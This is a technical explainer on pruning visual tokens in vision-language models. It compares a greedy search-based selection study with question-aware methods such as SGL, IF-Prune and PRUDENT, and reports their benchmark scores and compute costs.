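There are too many possible subsets of tokens to check them all, so Cho and colleagues looked for a good subset and don't claim to have found the best one. One document image they used has 945 visual tokens, and there are roughly 10²⁴⁹ ways to keep 30% of them.

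### Scoring a set of tokens

The search needs a measure of how well a set of tokens represents an image. Cho and colleagues wanted one set per image that would serve many questions, so they had GPT-5.6 write about 34 short questions and answers for each image. They then measured how much probability the pruned model gives to each reference answer. If the answer has L text tokens, and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_L, the score for that question is

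f(S) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

where S is the set of visual tokens kept. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6. The value of a set is its average score over the image's questions.

At each position, the model receives the correct earlier part of the answer, so one pass scores the whole answer. The score also gives partial credit, since a visual token that reveals only the first digit of a number raises it even if the model would still get the number wrong.

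The kept tokens retain their original order and positions, so the search avoids the damage that position repair fixes in other methods.

### Adding one token at a time

The search starts with no visual tokens, tries adding each available one, keeps the one that raises the average score most, and repeats. This works well if each new token usually adds less than the one before, which is broadly true of visual evidence. It can miss two tokens that are useful only together, because neither raises the score much on its own.

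Scoring every candidate on every question takes a lot of compute, so Cho and colleagues drew a new random fifth of the questions at each step and compared all the remaining tokens on those. For the image with 945 tokens, which had 16 questions in this test, the search added 284 tokens, using four questions for each. This took about 900,000 scores and 28 minutes on one H100 GPU. Because each step adds to the previous set, one run gives a subset for every keep ratio up to 30%.

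Sampling half of the generated questions at each step of the search required less computation than using all of them, and it also found better tokens. At a keep ratio of 20%, it retained 96.6% of performance on average over three runs, while the full version retained 83.0%. Cho and colleagues suggest that the full version fits the generated questions too closely. This can't be the only reason, since sampling also produced a higher final score on those questions.

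In another experiment, Cho and colleagues scored each candidate only on the fifth of the questions that it helped most, and the resulting tokens retained 96.9%. This suggests that the problem is averaging over all the questions, which probably favours tokens that help slightly with many questions over a token that is essential to one, such as the patch showing a date on a form.

### How close the searched tokens come to the full image

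Cho and colleagues tested the searched tokens on the benchmarks' own questions, which they had not used to score any subset. The main test covered 900 images and 2,226 questions from nine benchmarks. Averaged over six keep ratios from 5% to 30%, the searched tokens beat the strongest existing method by 10.1 points on Qwen3-VL-4B and 5.1 points on Gemma 4 E4B.

The table gives retained performance for Qwen3-VL-4B on a smaller set of 180 images. Cho and colleagues also ran two controls on this set. In the first, GPT-5.6 wrote its questions without any information about the benchmark. In the second, they deleted generated questions about the same facts as the benchmark's questions, then searched again.

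| Keep ratio | Searched | Searched, no benchmark information | Searched, overlapping questions deleted | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.2% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 77.2% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

With 20% of the tokens kept, the search recovered 77% of the best existing method's loss, or 48% without the overlapping questions. With 10% kept, it recovered 60%, or 15% without those questions. Deleting a similar share of questions at random reduced the recovery much less, so the search clearly benefits from information about which facts are tested.

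The overlap doesn't undermine the claim that a tenth of the tokens can contain enough information to answer the questions, because the pruned model still has to answer using only those tokens. The lower figures are a better guide to whether a selector could find such tokens without knowing the questions.

A search guided by correct answers might also find tokens that merely push the model towards those answers. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the tokens also helped with a task the search had not used, describing the images at length. On average, the two models gave better descriptions with the searched tokens than with tokens chosen by existing methods, at all six keep ratios.

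Both models gained most, and most consistently, on DocVQA and InfoVQA. Gains on ChartQA were also clear, especially when few tokens remained. In one favourable example, the model has to read Ernst & Young's revenue from a bar chart of 14 firms. It answers 249.5 with either all the tokens or the searched ones. With uniformly spaced tokens it answers 104.8, and with VisPruner's it answers 1900, both of which are other firms' revenues. Those tokens still contained legible numbers, but the model could no longer find the right one.

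The search had mixed results on MME and TextVQA. On MME, most methods scored about the same with Qwen3-VL at moderate keep ratios, and several existing methods beat the search with Gemma 4. On TextVQA, several also beat it with Qwen3-VL at larger keep ratios, so the search can miss better choices. TextVQA images had the fewest generated questions, 26 on average and as few as 2, so the search may not have protected all of the text. With Gemma 4, though, keeping only the searched tokens came close to the full-token score on TextVQA.

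The number of questions matters most for documents and infographics, probably because a page holds many separate facts. At a keep ratio of 20%, using only a quarter of the generated questions reduced retained performance over all nine benchmarks from 96.2% to 86.3%. More questions might therefore raise the lower bound further.

Describing an image requires more of the image's content than answering a question about it does, and descriptions suffered more when tokens were removed. In one set of runs on the smaller image set, the 30% of tokens chosen by the search retained 96% of performance on questions. An AI judge gave descriptions based on those tokens 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for descriptions based on all the tokens.

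### Letting a small model choose

The search takes half a GPU-hour per image, so it is useful only for diagnosis. The 14 methods it beat did not include SGL or IF-Prune, which use a small model to help choose the large model's tokens. Li, Xie and colleagues tested both with the same small model, which has 1 billion parameters. SGL relies on that model's attention, while IF-Prune adds a small set of trained weights that estimate each token's importance.

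The table shows InternVL3-38B's scores with 10% of its visual tokens. PRUDENT, from the same study, combines both rankings and answers some questions twice.

| Method | DocVQA | ChartQA | InfoVQA | RefCOCO test A | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 93.4 | 88.9 | 77.4 | 94.6 | 67.5 |
| VisionZip | 32.1 | 42.8 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 61.0 |
| CDPruner | 32.8 | 43.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 59.8 |
| FastV | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.2 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
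| SGL | 87.9 | 74.2 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.1 |
| IF-Prune | 87.1 | 76.5 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 66.4 |
| PRUDENT | 91.1 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 89.7 | 67.0 |

VisionZip lost 61.3 points on both DocVQA and RefCOCO. IF-Prune kept the same number of tokens and lost 6.3 and 7.2 points, so about nine tenths of VisionZip's loss on these benchmarks was avoidable. On GQA, the two methods differ by only 5.4 points.

Keeping 10% of the tokens also leaves InternVL3 with more of them than it would leave LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3 receives a 256-token thumbnail in addition to its image tiles, and this thumbnail makes up about 15% of the tokens for a DocVQA page. A typical page therefore has around 1,700 tokens, and 10% of that is about 170. LLaVA-1.5 would have to keep about 30% of its 576 tokens to have as many.

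### Why knowing the question is not enough

VisionZip chooses tokens without using the question, while SGL and IF-Prune use it. CDPruner and FastV also use the question, but they did little better than VisionZip on documents. CDPruner favours tokens that resemble the question's wording, and FastV uses attention from an early layer of the large model. Neither signal comes from a model that has located the answer.

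*VPRune* shows how a weak relevance score can do harm. CDPruner chooses the set S that maximises

log det(L_S) + 2 Σ log rᵢ,

where the matrix L_S records how similar the chosen tokens are to one another and rᵢ is the relevance of token i to the question. The first term rewards variety, and the second penalises tokens with low relevance. With natural logarithms, a token with a relevance of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 4.6, so the method may drop it even if nothing else in the set shows that part of the image. When the relevance term was removed, FastVLM-1.5B scored substantially higher on TextVQA and slightly higher on GQA at a keep ratio of 30%.

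A small model used to guide selection can also choose the wrong tokens. With 20% of its visual tokens, Gemma 4 31B scored 65.4 on ChartQA using VisionZip and only 52.0 using SGL, compared with 68.0 with all of them. On DocVQA, SGL did better, scoring 85.5 to VisionZip's 60.0. Question-aware selection works well when the selecting model can find the evidence, which it may do for some kinds of images but not others.

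### Answering again when a small model disagrees

The large model can't reliably detect when pruning has removed a detail the question needs, because it never receives the missing tokens. PRUDENT therefore relies on disagreement with a small 2-billion-parameter model that receives the full image. This checker helps decide which questions the large model answers again, but never supplies the final answer.

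The average budget stays the same because the first attempt uses fewer tokens. For a budget K, the large model first answers every question with K/2 of the tokens. It then answers up to a quarter of the questions again with 2K, so the average is

K/2 + ¼ × 2K = K.

At a budget of 10%, every question gets a first answer from 5% of the tokens, and a quarter of the questions get a second answer from 20%. Questions on which the models disagree get priority for a second answer, starting with those where the large model was least confident.

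Halving the first budget lowers the score, so the second answers have to make up for the loss. On the six text-rich benchmarks at a budget of 5%, halving lowered InternVL3-38B's score by about 5 points on the questions that the checker handled. Each second answer raised the score by 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so answering a quarter of the questions again added about 7.5 points. Over all questions, including those where the checker abstained, the net gain was 2.0 points. Choosing the quarter at random lowered the score by 2.0 points, and choosing it by the large model's confidence alone gave no gain.

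Re-answering accounts for a modest part of PRUDENT's lead over IF-Prune on text-rich benchmarks. At a budget of 2.5%, removing re-answering lowered retained performance by 2.4 points, averaged over the 38B and 8B models, while replacing PRUDENT's ranking with IF-Prune's lowered it by 7.8. On RefCOCO, the improvement came from the ranking. Re-answering had almost no effect there because the checker's confidence in its box coordinates was too low, so it abstained on nearly every question.

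### What the small models cost

The keep ratios for SGL, IF-Prune and PRUDENT count only the tokens that the large model processes. The small models still process every visual token, so these methods move part of the work to the small models instead of removing it. The table shows the computation required at a budget of 5%, relative to the same model using all its tokens.

| Method | Performance retained, 38B | Time per question, 38B | Computation, 38B | Time per question, 78B | Computation, 78B |
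|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% | 499 ms | 100% | 895 ms | 100% |
| All tokens, with draft | 100% | 475 ms | 103% | 811 ms | 102% |
| VisionZip | 40.9% | 336 ms | 45% | 536 ms | 29% |
| SGL | 85.4% | 368 ms | 48% | 567 ms | 31% |
| IF-Prune | 87.3% | 383 ms | 48% | 578 ms | 31% |
| PRUDENT | 92.7% | 421 ms | 55% | 569 ms | 35% |

With 95% of the tokens removed, VisionZip still used 45% of the original computation on the 38B model, probably mostly because the vision encoder still processes the whole image. The small model that SGL and IF-Prune use added only about 3 percentage points to the computation.

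The "with draft" row is the fair comparison for PRUDENT, because in both the large model checks a draft answer from the small model, which is faster than writing the answer from scratch. Compared with that row, PRUDENT saves 11% of the time per question on the 38B model and 30% on the 78B model.

The saving shrinks as the large model gets smaller. PRUDENT's two small models have a total of about 3 billion parameters. If compute is roughly parameters multiplied by tokens, they add about 4% of the language model's full compute at 78 billion parameters and 38% at 8 billion. Li, Xie and colleagues also tested a version that uses less compute, in which the 1-billion-parameter model does both jobs. On the 38B model it took 380 milliseconds and retained 92.1%, so it is the better choice in most cases.

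### Transcription and follow-up questions

A request to transcribe a page covers all of its text, so knowing the request helps a selector discard little besides blank paper. DocPrune's question-based stage has the same limit. SGL would also need its small model to write a transcript before it could rank the tokens by attention, and much of the transcription work would then already be done. PRUDENT's checker doesn't help, because it abstains when its answer is longer than ten words. Two long transcripts rarely match word for word, so a difference between them is weak evidence of pruning's effect.

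Choosing tokens for one question can also hurt answers to follow-up questions. If a user asks for an invoice's total and then for its date, the tokens kept for the total may not include the date. Cho and colleagues cite a test in the *SparseVILA* study in which a greedy search chose tokens for one question, and the model's answers got worse in later rounds of the conversation. A system could store all the visual tokens and select again for each question, but the large model would have to process a new set each time, whereas with question-blind selection it can process one set and reuse the result.

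A question-blind selector has to cover whatever a user might ask, so it should need more tokens than a question-aware one. The search by Cho and colleagues gives some idea of how many. With the overlapping questions excluded, Qwen3-VL-4B retained 77% of its performance using 10% of its visual tokens and 91% using 20%. SGL, which is question-aware, retained 90% using 10%, but on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B and a different set of benchmarks.

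### What is still lost at 2.5–5%

The table shows InternVL3-38B's scores at the two tightest budgets in the main comparison.

| Benchmark | All tokens | IF-Prune, 5% | PRUDENT, 5% | IF-Prune, 2.5% | PRUDENT, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| DocVQA | 93.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 77.2 | 85.5 |
| OCRBench | 85.4 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| ChartQA | 88.9 | 63.4 | 78.2 | 52.2 | 71.9 |
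| InfoVQA | 77.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| RefCOCO test A | 94.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

With 2.5% of the visual tokens, PRUDENT retained 99% of its full-token performance on POPE and 92% on DocVQA, but only 74–81% on the other four benchmarks. At that level, a DocVQA page has about 43 tokens on average. That is often enough to read one field on a form, but an infographic question may require comparing several numbers in different places.

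When the selector drops the relevant text, the model can rarely recover it from the remaining tokens. Li, Xie and colleagues tested this on 820 text questions that InternVL3 had answered correctly with all its visual tokens but incorrectly with 1% of them. In each image, they replaced the text that held the answer with the model's wrong answer, and kept tokens at the same positions. The full model's answer changed to match the edit in 70–75% of cases, but the pruned model's answer stayed the same in about 90%. Mixing between patches in the encoder had therefore preserved little usable information about the text. Because the test included only questions on which pruning had already failed, it can't measure how often such mixing lets a pruned model answer correctly.

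Other failures happen even though some of the evidence remains. With 5% of the tokens kept, the model had lost every token covering the answer in only 16–18% of the failures on text-rich questions. In the rest, it may have lost one digit of a number or the label that showed which number to read, or it may have had the necessary tokens and failed to use them.

The RefCOCO results are evidence for this last possibility. When PRUDENT kept 2.5% of the tokens, InternVL3-8B's score fell from 94.3 to 89.1, while the 38B model's fell from 94.6 to 72.6. The same small model ranks the tokens in both cases, so the two models probably kept the same patches. The larger model's extra loss must then come from how its encoder represents those patches or how its language model uses them.

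The 38B model could locate the objects in RefCOCO without most of the full-resolution tokens, but it needed the right ones to read a page. Given only the thumbnail, a coarse view that supplies about 21% of the usual tokens, it scored 94.4 on RefCOCO, compared with 89.7 for PRUDENT at 10%. On DocVQA, it scored 64.3 with the thumbnail, while PRUDENT reached 91.1 with fewer tokens.
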